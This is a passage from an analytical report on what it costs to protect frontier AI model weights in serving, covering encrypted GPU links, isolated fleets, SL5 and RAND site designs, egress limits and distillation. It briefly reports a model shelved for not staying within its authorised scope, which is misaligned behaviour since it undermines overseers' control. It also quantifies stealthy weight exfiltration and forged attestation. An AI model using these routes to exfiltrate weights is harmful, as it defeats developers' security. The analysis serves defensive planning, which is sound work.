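| 17.5% | $1.35 | 33% | $505 million |
| 35% | $1.71 | 15% | $1.28 billion |

Good software is worth more here than a lower price for the machines. Cutting the loss from 35% to 3% would save Anthropic about $1.2 billion every six months, enough to pay for a very large engineering team.

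Even with the 35% loss, Anthropic would have had a gross margin of about 78%, but it would have needed 54% more machines for the same output. Serving paying customers used up to 27% of its computing, so it would have had to move as much as 15% of the total away from research and other work.

The other running costs are small. Protection reserves 0.7 of a B200's about 183 gigabytes of memory. It doesn't increase power use, and a GPU that spends more time waiting uses less electricity.

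### Loading a model through the encrypted link

Weights cross the link between the main processor and the accelerator every time a replica starts. Encryption slows this link far more than it slows a running model. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at about 10 gigabytes per second to each B200 GPU. A single processor core does the encrypting for each GPU. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

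A 500-gigabyte model spread over eight GPUs puts 62.5 gigabytes on each. If all eight load at the same time, this takes:

62.5 / 10 = about 6.3 seconds

Without protection, the link carries 51.6 gigabytes per second, so loading takes 1.2 seconds. Elsewhere, Asad and Grunseid give the protected rate as only 3.5 gigabytes per second and don't explain the difference. At that rate, loading would take about 18 seconds.

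The delay matters only if the rest of the system is faster than the encrypted link. Disks in typical cloud servers supply at most 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, per second for each accelerator, according to Zhang and colleagues. At that rate, each of the eight GPUs would need 50 seconds to load its 62.5 gigabytes from disk, with or without encryption. Encryption most affects fast loading from host memory. FlashBoot loaded the 805-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto four accelerators in 2.1 seconds. Over encrypted links carrying 10 gigabytes per second to each accelerator, the transfer alone would take about 20 seconds.

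In return, the processor encrypts any copies of the weights in a confidential virtual machine's host memory, so a developer can keep them ready there and the operator can't read them.

For a replica that runs all day, five extra seconds of loading hardly matter:

| How often a machine loads the model | Machine time lost to five extra seconds |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 0.006% |
| Every ten hours, as on a spot machine | 0.014% |
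| Every ten minutes | 0.8% |
| Every 30 seconds | 17% |

Ordinary daily scaling therefore requires almost no extra machine time, though a replica that takes six seconds to load instead of one may miss a short burst of traffic. The added loading time is a serious problem for operators that save money by constantly swapping models.

### Swapping models under encryption

In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested confidential computing on one H100 GPU with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU could run only one model at a time, so the system collected requests for each model and swapped that model in once there was a batch. Each test lasted 20 minutes.

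Protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. With a 40-second limit, the protected system finished about 50% of requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%. With an 80-second limit, both finished over 90%.

Nearly all of the difference came from loading models onto the GPU. Once loaded, a model processed requests at the same rate in both modes. The difference would probably be smaller for a normal chatbot, because every answer in the test was only 50 tokens long and the GPU spent more than half its time on things other than answering, mostly loading.

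Aegaeon, which Alibaba uses to swap models in the middle of an answer, would face a similar problem. In the earlier example, three models share a chip, and switching takes a total of three seconds per round. At 10 gigabytes per second, loading three average models of 25.1 gigabytes each would take about 7.5 seconds. To keep its readers supplied with text, each model would then need a turn of 7.5 seconds instead of three, so a full round would take 30 seconds instead of 12. A user who just missed a turn would wait 22.5 seconds for the next one instead of nine. The intermediate results of unfinished answers would have to cross the same slow link, lengthening the wait further.

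Encryption therefore reduces the saving from packing many models onto few chips. Protection costs much less for a developer that keeps one model on the same machines for weeks, which also exposes the weights to the fewest machines.

### Moving weights between servers

Encryption also slows the copying of weights from a running replica to a new one. The effect should be small within one server, since NVLink loses only 11 to 18% of its speed, but the loss can be far greater between servers.

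Fast transfers between servers usually go straight from a GPU's memory to the network card. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this path, so the data must pass through the main processors on both sides. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 for unprotected ones. At those speeds, sending a 500-gigabyte model over one connection would take 167 seconds instead of 12.5. A developer might go back to keeping a copy on every server, although those copies would at least be encrypted.

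The same restriction affects services that read prompts on one group of servers and write answers on another. Operators split the work this way to use each group more efficiently, but it requires moving each conversation's intermediate results quickly between the groups. Asad and Grunseid say this is harder to set up with protection on, but they did not measure the overhead.

A newer standard called TDISP would let the GPU and the network card join the protected area directly, which should restore the fast path. It needs hardware and driver support that was not yet available for the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

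### Costs that nobody has published

The B200 tests didn't include attestation or the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start. The 1.16 seconds that Schambach and colleagues measured is for one machine. If a developer added 600 machines each morning and checked them one after another, the last would wait nearly 12 minutes. A real key server would check many at once, but no published test shows how a large key server performs or what happens to a fleet when the server fails. Replicas already running would have their keys and could continue during a failure, but new ones couldn't start.

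The tests also leave out frontier models. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran had 397 billion parameters. A model with a terabyte of weights would fit in one server with eight B200s, which together have about 1.46 terabytes of memory, so it might avoid the slow path between servers. But operators often spread large mixture-of-experts models over many servers, and nobody has published the cost of doing that with protection on.

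Protection also makes faults harder to find. It switches off detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, because an attacker could use them to learn about protected data. Anthropic took weeks to track down the TPU faults of 2025. Engineers with fewer tools would probably need longer, and customers would get worse answers in the meantime.

The slowdown is hard to measure. Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% loss in an early test when the real loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the machine before every later test.

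### What the protection stops

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that people with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data center shouldn't be able to see model weights or keys "through normal platform control". This covers an administrator who reads the machine's memory and a thief who takes a disk.

The same document lists what the protection doesn't stop:

- a flaw in the serving software inside the protected machine
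- a harmful software image from the model's own developer
- a dishonest or hacked administrator of the key server
- side channels
- physical attacks

The operator can also still switch the machine off.

Schambach and colleagues warn that many clouds manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their own system gives the key only to the approved serving program and disables copying of that program's memory. This added about 15 milliseconds to startup and no measurable overhead afterwards. A developer could also keep the administrator's role for itself.

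Attested serving therefore moves some of the risk from the operators to the developer's key server. Suppose six operators each have an independent 1% annual risk of theft, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 5.9%. If attested serving stops four out of five thefts at each operator but the key server adds a 0.5% risk, that chance falls to 1.7%. These numbers are assumptions, but they show why a developer with many operators gains more than a developer with one, whose risk would fall only from 1% to 0.7%.

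### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, but sources disagree about Nvidia's newer chips. Chrapek and colleagues say the B100 encrypts both its memory and its NVLink traffic, though they could not test one.

Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory on the Blackwell chips they used, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only the links and the command channel. Their measurements don't settle whether the memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow the newer chips noticeably, as it does main processors, yet the B200's memory showed no slowdown. Either the encryption barely slows the chip or the chip doesn't encrypt its memory. NVIDIA's threat model doesn't settle the question either, because NVIDIA could meet its promise about normal platform control with access controls alone.

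A developer that needs encrypted memory on Blackwell should get written confirmation for the exact chip.

Main processors do encrypt their memory, so a developer could keep a model's weights in encrypted memory by serving it without GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues ran models this way on Intel processors and found that the protection usually reduced throughput by less than 10%. But a model with 70 billion parameters already took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than people read, so this approach is too slow for a frontier model.

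### Attackers who can touch the machine

Physical attacks are the most serious gap for a developer that rents from many operators, because each operator's technicians can touch the servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports, from protected machines with Intel and AMD processors. With a signing key, they could also make an unprotected Nvidia GPU workload look protected.

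Another group had disclosed an attack called Battering RAM a few weeks earlier. It also requires physical access, uses about $50 worth of parts, and broke the protections on Intel and AMD servers that use an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to stop physical attacks.

A stolen signing key could do more damage than access to one server's memory. A thief could use it to sign a false report for a machine he controls, and a key server that accepted the report would send him the key that decrypts the weights. The developer can make this harder by accepting reports only from machines it has individually registered, and only over a network it controls. It would also need to withdraw a machine's registration whenever somebody opens the case without permission, which it can only do if cameras, seals or guards detect it.

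RAND's SL4 requires protected hardware that resists physical attacks, so a developer can't reach it just by switching on Nvidia's confidential mode in an ordinary data center. Encryption may reduce throughput by only a few percent, but the developer also has to pay for control of the building.

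## What dedicated and isolated serving fleets cost

A building is easier to control when no other customers use it. A *dedicated fleet* is a group of machines that a developer reserves for itself or for a single model. In an *isolated fleet*, the developer also tightly restricts network connections and physical access to the machines. Both usually leave more machines idle than a shared fleet does. Isolation also slows updates, requires more staff and can take years to prepare.

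### The price of not sharing

Demand fluctuates, so a developer needs more replicas than the average load would keep busy. A rule of thumb from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how many:

N = R + b × √R

R is the average load, expressed as the number of replicas it would keep fully busy. N is the number of replicas the developer needs. The safety margin b is higher if the developer wants fewer users to wait.

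With an average load of R = 100 and b = 2, the developer needs 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 replicas. If it instead gives four large customers their own fleets, each with an average load of 25, each fleet needs 25 + 2 × 5 = 35 replicas. The four fleets together need 140, about 17% more. On the hypothetical $24 server, this would raise the cost of a million tokens from 80 cents to 93.

A shared fleet needs fewer spare replicas than separate fleets because random fluctuations in demand partly cancel out. When one customer is unusually busy, another is often quiet. Splitting a fleet into k equal parts multiplies the total spare capacity needed by √k, so four parts need twice as much as one shared fleet.

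The effect depends heavily on the size of the fleet:

| Average load in replicas | One fleet | Four separate fleets | Extra replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 50% |
| 100 | 120 | 140 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 10,400 | 2% |

Dedicated machines waste little capacity when they serve a very popular model, but an old model that a few customers still use may need several times as many replicas as it keeps busy.

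### When the rule misleads

The rule assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that a replica can serve any request sent to its own fleet but none sent to another.

A replica handles a batch of requests at once, but setting b = 2 treats it as if it handled one at a time. If each replica serves 250 users at once, a load of 100 replicas means 25,000 users. If those users act independently, the typical random fluctuation is √25,000, or about 158 users, which is fewer than one replica serves. Splitting the fleet in four would then require only about 1% more capacity, even if each part kept enough spare capacity for twice its typical fluctuation. Real users are less independent, since one company may submit thousands of documents at once. A developer therefore has to measure b from its own traffic, and 2 may be much too high for a busy chatbot.

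Sharing also saves less when peaks coincide. If demand from all four customers rises by 20% at once, each separate fleet needs 30 replicas and the shared fleet needs 120, so sharing saves nothing. When demand has both random and common fluctuations, the saving falls in between. If every customer's load rises each afternoon, bringing the combined average to 150, the rule gives 175 replicas for one shared fleet and 200 for four separate ones, or 14% more.

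Separate fleets are most expensive when their peaks alternate. Suppose customers in Asia and America each keep 80 replicas busy by day and 20 by night, and one region's day is the other's night. The total load is always 100 replicas, so a shared fleet needs 120, including spare capacity. If local rules force the developer to serve each region from its own fleet, each fleet needs 98 for its daytime peak. That makes 196 in total, 63% more than the shared fleet.

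The rule counts only the machines needed for serving. A developer can lend idle machines from a shared or dedicated fleet to its researchers, but idle machines in an isolated fleet can only run jobs that meet the site's security requirements.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a site built only to run finished models and protect them from the most capable states (SL5). The design divides the system into strictly separated zones connected by *data diodes*, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so data can't travel back.

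Questions and answers travel in opposite directions, so they need separate one-way links. Of the two, only the outgoing link could carry weights out, so the site also has to control what passes through it. RAND's design uses formally verified protocols for data that crosses between zones, meaning engineers prove mathematically that the protocols follow their specification. Such proofs are much easier for simple systems, and RAND wants the site to have only the features it needs, designed for that purpose from the overall concept down to the circuits.

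The receiver on a one-way link can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for a missing piece, so the sender has to add redundant data. This takes little extra bandwidth for text, but ordinary internet software is unsuitable for such links.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and advises interested organisations to start detailed design and prototyping.

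Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a similar design exercise in more detail. Comer works at RAND and Young is a consultant. They first listed the steps an AI data center has to perform, then removed every step and feature it could do without, and only afterwards decided how to control the rest. They settled on:

- intermittent service that tolerates delays
- fixed software and no networking
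- custom equipment for a single purpose
- restricted deliveries of physical goods
- as few people on site as possible

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a developer has to pay for a different kind of site to reach this level, because gradually tightening security at a site it already rents won't be enough.

Intermittent service would suit overnight analysis of documents, but not a public chatbot or an emergency service that needs answers as soon as a disaster strikes. Each use therefore needs its own compromise, and the cost of one such site may be of little use in estimating the cost of another.

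Fixed software also raises costs, though less visibly, because the site misses improvements to serving software. If those improvements raise throughput by 3% a month, a site that installs them every six months would produce on average about 7% less than one that installs them monthly. It might also serve an old model for months after a better one comes out. That would be a serious problem for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from new models, but a government office that needs one reliable model may not mind.

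### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for a developer that wants this level of protection for its most capable models. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data center companies. They expect an attacker roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

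The draft keeps the strongest models on a network with no connection to the internet. Within that network, machines that need the weights sit in *Weight Enclaves*, which have stricter rules. Several of these would directly affect serving:

- **Location.** Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility, and no network may connect enclaves directly. Large files such as weights move between them on encrypted drives.
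- **Software.** An enclave runs only tested and cryptographically signed code. Engineers may not write and try out code there interactively.
- **Outgoing data.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if a thief controls the software.
- **Chips.** Accelerators control access to their own memory, encrypt data they send each other and resist physical tampering.
- **People.** Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

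A developer that used several enclaves couldn't start replicas at another site by sending weights over a network. A courier might need a day to deliver them, which is acceptable for a new model but too slow during a surge in demand. Requests are much smaller than weights, so the developer could perhaps send requests to whichever enclave has room, which would preserve some of the benefit of a shared fleet.

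The biggest commercial obstacle is that the network has no public-facing systems. RAND's original description of SL5 made an exception to complete isolation for production use. Thiergart and colleagues instead plan for internal use, because they expect the strongest models to become more valuable for automated research than for sale to customers. A developer that put a model on this network would give up selling live access to it over the internet, and the lost revenue could far exceed the cost of the building. The developer could still keep less sensitive models outside the network.

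### Why an SL5 site takes years

The first version of the standard focuses on measures that a developer can't add at short notice. The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure area have to form a continuous barrier. Shielding has to keep electromagnetic signals from leaking out, because a well-equipped spy could extract information from them. Thiergart and colleagues require the shielding for racks that hold the protected models to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Entrances need interlocking doors that admit people only after checks, and guards have to answer some alarms within five minutes.

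Chips take even longer to change. A manufacturer has to include security features before it finalises a chip's design, so developers need to negotiate for them years before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory isolation of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor.

They don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time, whereas RAND says its design can be built today with proven technologies. The two views may be compatible, because a site with few functions and very limited connections can rely less on each chip's own defences. A tamper-resistant chip would still help if a technician turned out to be a spy.

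The aim is to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Either target is realistic only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff already exist, so a developer must spend money before it knows whether it will need the protection.

Whether it is worth preparing a building for SL5 in advance depends on how likely the developer is to need it. Suppose preparing the building now adds $50 million and the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance it will need SL5. Preparation then pays off if adapting or replacing the building later would cost more than $200 million. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, also argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that retrofitting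 them is sometimes impossible.

### How many people a secure area needs

Keeping two people at a post around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. If each employee works 35 hours a week on site after holidays and training, the post needs about ten employees. At an assumed $300,000 per employee per year, the post costs $3 million a year. Running 20 of the $24-an-hour servers costs $4.2 million a year, so one post would add about 70% to the cost of a fleet that size, but only 1.4% to the cost of a 1,000-server fleet.

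A large site would need more posts, and this estimate leaves out guards, vetting and the staff who escort outside technicians. Thiergart and colleagues want thorough interviews for the most trusted employees and rescreening every 13 months. Finding enough suitable people may be harder than paying them, especially if a developer needs them quickly.

For comparison, Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Their work supported a lower level of protection, which wasn't meant to stop targeted attacks by states. The figure also covers the whole company, so it doesn't measure how many people an isolated fleet would need.

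### What the standards leave uncertain

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to manipulate an AI model. They also doubt that long-distance network links can be secured against attacks by states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

Some of the smaller open questions could change the cost a great deal. An enclave might need a separate rack, room or building, and a contractor can't give a firm price until that is decided. The racks might need less shielding than the draft specifies. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't chosen the limits on outgoing data, and they ask whether it means much for a company to certify its own site.

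NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is less demanding. It suggests limiting how fast data can enter and leave some high-security sites, and it warns about the risks of sharing accelerators between customers. It also recommends building in security from the start, partly because fixing problems later costs more. But the draft covers only the computing environment. Much of the extra cost of isolation comes from the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff, which the draft leaves to other work.

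The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, and notes that serving complicates the problem further. A customer therefore can't tell from an existing certificate whether a site can keep weights secret, and a developer can't estimate the price of isolation from what it already pays for certification.

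Neither RAND's summary of its data center nor the SL5 draft gives a construction budget or an operating cost. Any estimate of the total cost is a guess until someone builds a site and publishes what they spent.

### Limiting what can leave

A cheaper but partial measure is to limit outgoing data, which relies on weights being huge and answers small. In its 2025 account, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is data leaving a protected environment). It hoped to lower the limits until a thief who had broken into its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before anyone noticed.

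Such limits slow only outgoing data, so new weights can still arrive at full speed. Anthropic found that to introduce the limits it had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. It described the limits as a step towards cutting weights off from outside networks altogether, if that becomes necessary.

The busy server in the earlier example produces 10,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 40 kilobytes a second. If the limit allows exactly that much, one terabyte of weights takes:

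1,000,000,000,000 / 40,000 = 25 million seconds, or 289 days

But 10,000 such servers together need to send 400 megabytes a second. A thief who controls all of them, and can use the whole allowance, needs only 42 minutes:

| What the thief sends | From one server | From 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, using the whole limit | 289 days | 42 minutes |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter | 72 days | 10 minutes |
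| 1 terabyte, hidden in 1% of the traffic | 79 years | 2.9 days |

A limit set for the whole fleet therefore gets weaker as the developer sells more tokens. If only the outer gateway has a limit, a thief on a single server might use most of the fleet's 400 megabytes a second. Separate limits on each server would hold him to 40 kilobytes a second, but a thief who broke into many servers could still take a different part of the model from each.

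A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out the customers' answers, so the developer should notice quickly. But the theft would take only 42 minutes, and an investigation by people could easily take longer, so the developer needs an automatic system to cut the connection. A thief who used 1% of the traffic would be harder to spot, but the developer would have days to find him.

A developer can lower the limit without losing customers by having the server send tokens as numbers, which take less space than text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each number needs 18 bits, or 2.25 bytes, compared with about four bytes for a token as text. A gateway outside the protected area could turn the numbers into text. The full-fleet theft would then take 74 minutes.

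Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If three-quarters of the tokens are reasoning that users never see, the output limit can fall by three-quarters. With both measures, stealing a terabyte from the whole fleet would take almost five hours. Neither helps much with a model that produces video, because its legitimate output may be too large for any useful limit.

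A strict limit on outbound data also complicates error reports and backups. A normal crash report can contain a copy of a machine's memory, which the limit would block, so engineers would have to investigate inside the protected area or send out a short summary. The devices that enforce the limit may be cheap compared with the accelerators, but Anthropic hasn't published what the engineering work costs.

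### Comparing shared, dedicated and isolated serving

The table compares the three arrangements for an average load of 100 replicas. Entries marked "estimate" rest on the assumptions above.

| | Shared | Dedicated | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare replicas | 20 (estimate) | 40 if the load is split in four (estimate) | The same, or more if sites can't exchange requests (estimate) |
| Use of idle machines | Other customers or research | The developer's own research, after deleting the weights | Only jobs approved for the site |
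| Software updates | Days to weeks (estimate) | About the same | Weeks to months (estimate) |
| Staffing | Mostly the operator's normal staff | The same, plus some checks by the developer | About ten people per two-person post, plus guards and escorts (estimate) |
| Time to prepare | Minutes to days on an approved cloud (estimate) | Weeks if the site exists (estimate) | Years if it needs new buildings or chips |
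| Published cost of the whole arrangement | None for a frontier model | None for a frontier model | None |

A rough budget shows which of these costs matter at different sizes. Suppose each replica fills one of the $24-an-hour servers, the developer splits its fleet in four, and isolated sites update their software every six months. The four parts of the smaller isolated fleet are in one secured area and share one two-person post, while the larger isolated fleet has ten posts.

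| Annual cost | Average load of 100 replicas | Average load of 10,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| One shared fleet | $25.2 million | $2.14 billion |
| Extra spare machines | $4.2 million | $42 million |
| Extra machines because of old software | $2.2 million | $165 million |
| Two-person posts | $3 million | $30 million |
| Total of the listed extras | $9.4 million (37%) | $237 million (11%) |
| Building, shielding, vetting and custom equipment | Unknown | Unknown |

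Spare machines and staff are the main added costs for the small fleet, while slow updates are the largest for the big one. Encryption would add a few percent more if the software is well tuned. A dedicated fleet without isolation adds only the cost of the extra spare machines, which in this example is 17% for the small fleet and 2% for the big one, and it keeps other customers' programs off the machines.

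Large isolated fleets are cheaper per token, but they also send out more data, so limits on outgoing data protect them less. A developer could divide 10,000 servers into 100 cells with separate limits. Each cell would send 4 megabytes a second, so stealing a terabyte from one would take 2.9 days. The cells could still share spare capacity if a gateway sent each request to any cell with room. But a thief who got into every cell at once would need only 42 minutes, the same as for an undivided fleet. To prevent this, the cells would need separate administrators and passwords, and the developer would have to pay for more staff.

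## Serving smaller models while keeping the largest weights inside

A fleet that serves the public is hard to isolate because it is large and sends out a lot of data. A developer can avoid part of this problem by selling access to a smaller model and keeping its largest one on a few well-guarded machines. The smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but the developer gives up the revenue the larger one could have earned.

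The usual way to get a good small model is *distillation*, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student.

### How distillation works

In its simplest form, distillation has four steps:

1. Engineers collect prompts that cover what the student should be able to do.
2. The teacher answers them. Engineers throw out bad answers, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running a piece of code.
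3. The student predicts each answer token by token, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable.
4. Engineers test the student, find the subjects where it is weak, and collect more prompts on those.

The student learns more from each token if it also sees the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. Training then reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities, which engineers often measure like this:

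gap = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose a sentence begins "The contract ends in", and the teacher gives "March" 90%, "April" 9% and "Friday" 1%. If the student gives them 60%, 10% and 30%, the gap is 0.32. The gap falls to zero when the two models agree. The student would learn only that the next word was "March" from the teacher's text alone. From the probabilities, it also learns that "April" was plausible and "Friday" was not.

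In a newer variant of distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher rates every token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

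Distilling a large model into smaller ones requires the large model's weights on only a few machines. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the smaller models on about 800,000 examples. If an example averages 5,000 tokens, the set totals 4 billion tokens. Even if a $24-an-hour server produces only 9 million tokens an hour with such a large model, 20 servers could generate them all in a day for about $11,000.

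### How much ability survives

DeepSeek's January 2025 report is useful because it gives scores for a teacher model and several students on the same tests. Today's models score higher, but laboratories that keep their weights secret rarely publish such comparisons.

| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
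| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The largest student model has a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and scores 87 to 91% as high as the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student scores 57 to 70% as high. That range slightly overstates how much of the teacher's ability it retains, because the science test is multiple choice with four options and guessing alone would score 25%.

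A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 47.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 72.6% for the student trained with one. But all three tests consist of short problems with checkable answers, so a student that does well on them may still be much worse than its teacher at a week-long programming project.

A small model is cheaper to serve because it has fewer parameters to read from memory, which leaves room for bigger batches, and because it usually needs less arithmetic per token. The reduction in arithmetic can be smaller than the parameter counts suggest. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its 32-billion-parameter student needs 86% as much arithmetic. That student mainly saves memory, since its weights take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on one H100, while R1 needs more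 than one eight-H100 server. The 7-billion-parameter student also cuts the arithmetic by about 80%.

Amazon advertises distilled models on its Bedrock service as up to 75% cheaper than the originals, with less than 2% loss of accuracy on tasks such as answering questions about a company's documents. Those figures are a seller's best case for narrow tasks. If serving costs also fell by 75%, a million tokens on the hypothetical server would cost 28 cents instead of $1.11, and each server could handle four times as many customers. For a developer that can't get enough machines, the extra capacity may matter more than the savings.

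*The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of Behemoth, an unreleased model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and Behemoth uses 288 billion. Meta published Maverick's weights, so secrecy wasn't the purpose.

### What a thief would get

In the earlier example, a developer that serves its largest model through six operators has a 5.9% chance of losing it in a year. If it keeps that model at one of the six and runs only the student at the other five, the chance of losing the large model falls to 1%, and the chance of losing the student is 4.9%.

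How much this helps depends on how much less harm a stolen student would do than the stolen large model. If theft of the large model counts as 100 units of harm, serving it everywhere causes an expected 5.9 units a year. Serving only the student and keeping the large model inside cuts that to about 3.0 if a stolen student does 40 units of harm, but only to 5.4 if the student is so good that its theft does 90. Better distillation therefore makes the strategy less useful for security, even as it makes it more attractive to customers.

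A thief who gets the student can often remove its refusals of harmful requests by training it a little more. He can also learn its design from its files, which show the number and shape of its layers, how it divides work among experts and which number formats it uses. The teacher may well share much of that design. The files don't contain the training program or a list of the data, though a model can sometimes be made to repeat passages it was trained on. The student is also a better starting point for the thief's own training than an untrained model.

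Other developers can still imitate a model on sale by training on the answers they buy. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit this, and that its amended filing gives no further detail on how much revenue such customers bring in. If the large model is kept off the market, imitators can copy only the smaller student model's answers, which should make their imitations weaker.

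The developer also has to move the student out of the protected site without creating a way for the teacher's weights to leave too. A file of the 4 billion tokens in the earlier example takes up only 9 gigabytes at 2.25 bytes per token. If the file also lists the 100 most likely tokens at every step with their probabilities, each step takes about 425 bytes and the file grows to 1.7 terabytes. That is larger than a terabyte of weights, so a limit on outgoing data strict enough to prevent theft of the weights would also block the file. It is safer to train the student inside the protected site and approve a single export of its finished weights.

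### Three practices that are easy to confuse

When news reports call a model "unreleased", "restricted" or "limited", its developer may be using it only inside the company, serving it to selected customers, or serving it widely with some functions blocked. Only internal use keeps the weights off the machines that serve customers.

A developer that serves a model only to selected customers may need fewer machines, and it knows who is sending requests. But the weights are still in production, possibly in several companies' data centers. Blocking some of the model's functions doesn't reduce the number of machines. If a separate filter does the blocking, a thief who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

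| Model | Practice | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Internal use | No plan to release it |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Internal use, with published results | Not clear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned release shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected customers | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected customers at first | Evaluation |
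| GPT-6 Astra | Wide release, with advanced cyber functions blocked | Misuse in cyberattacks |

Model 2 is the clearest example of internal use. Anthropic described it in an August 2026 risk report as slightly more capable than Mythos 5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光* (2026). On a test of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development, Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic's staff use both models heavily for coding, generating data and running agents. A stronger model isn't necessarily larger, so Model 2 may not cost more to serve.

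OpenAI's mathematics model brings the company attention without customers sending it requests. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the model wrote. A few thousand pages of proofs reveal much less about a model than open access to it would. Publishing a model's output instead of serving the model works for research results, which are worth publishing once, but not for a customer who wants help with his own contract.

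OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved it because of how it behaved in tests. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a model of the same generation. The names alone don't show that Sol is smaller than Astra or was distilled from it, so the pair isn't evidence that OpenAI has adopted the strategy described here.

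Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. In its announcement, Anthropic said it restricted access because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Participants could use the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A cloud can sell a model without holding its weights, but the example shows that having few customers is weak evidence of where a model's weights are.

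Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). In late October, the newsletter thezvi described the model as still in its evaluation period. Such a restriction may last only weeks, after which the company places the weights wherever it serves customers' requests.

OpenAI took that path with GPT-6 Astra within days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users and Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds soon afterwards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This restriction protects against misuse by customers, but someone who stole the weights could also use the full abilities.

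Weight theft was not the main stated or reported reason for the restriction in any of these cases. Internal use still protects the weights as a side effect, but a developer that holds a model back for safety tests will presumably release it once it passes.

### What a developer loses by holding a model back

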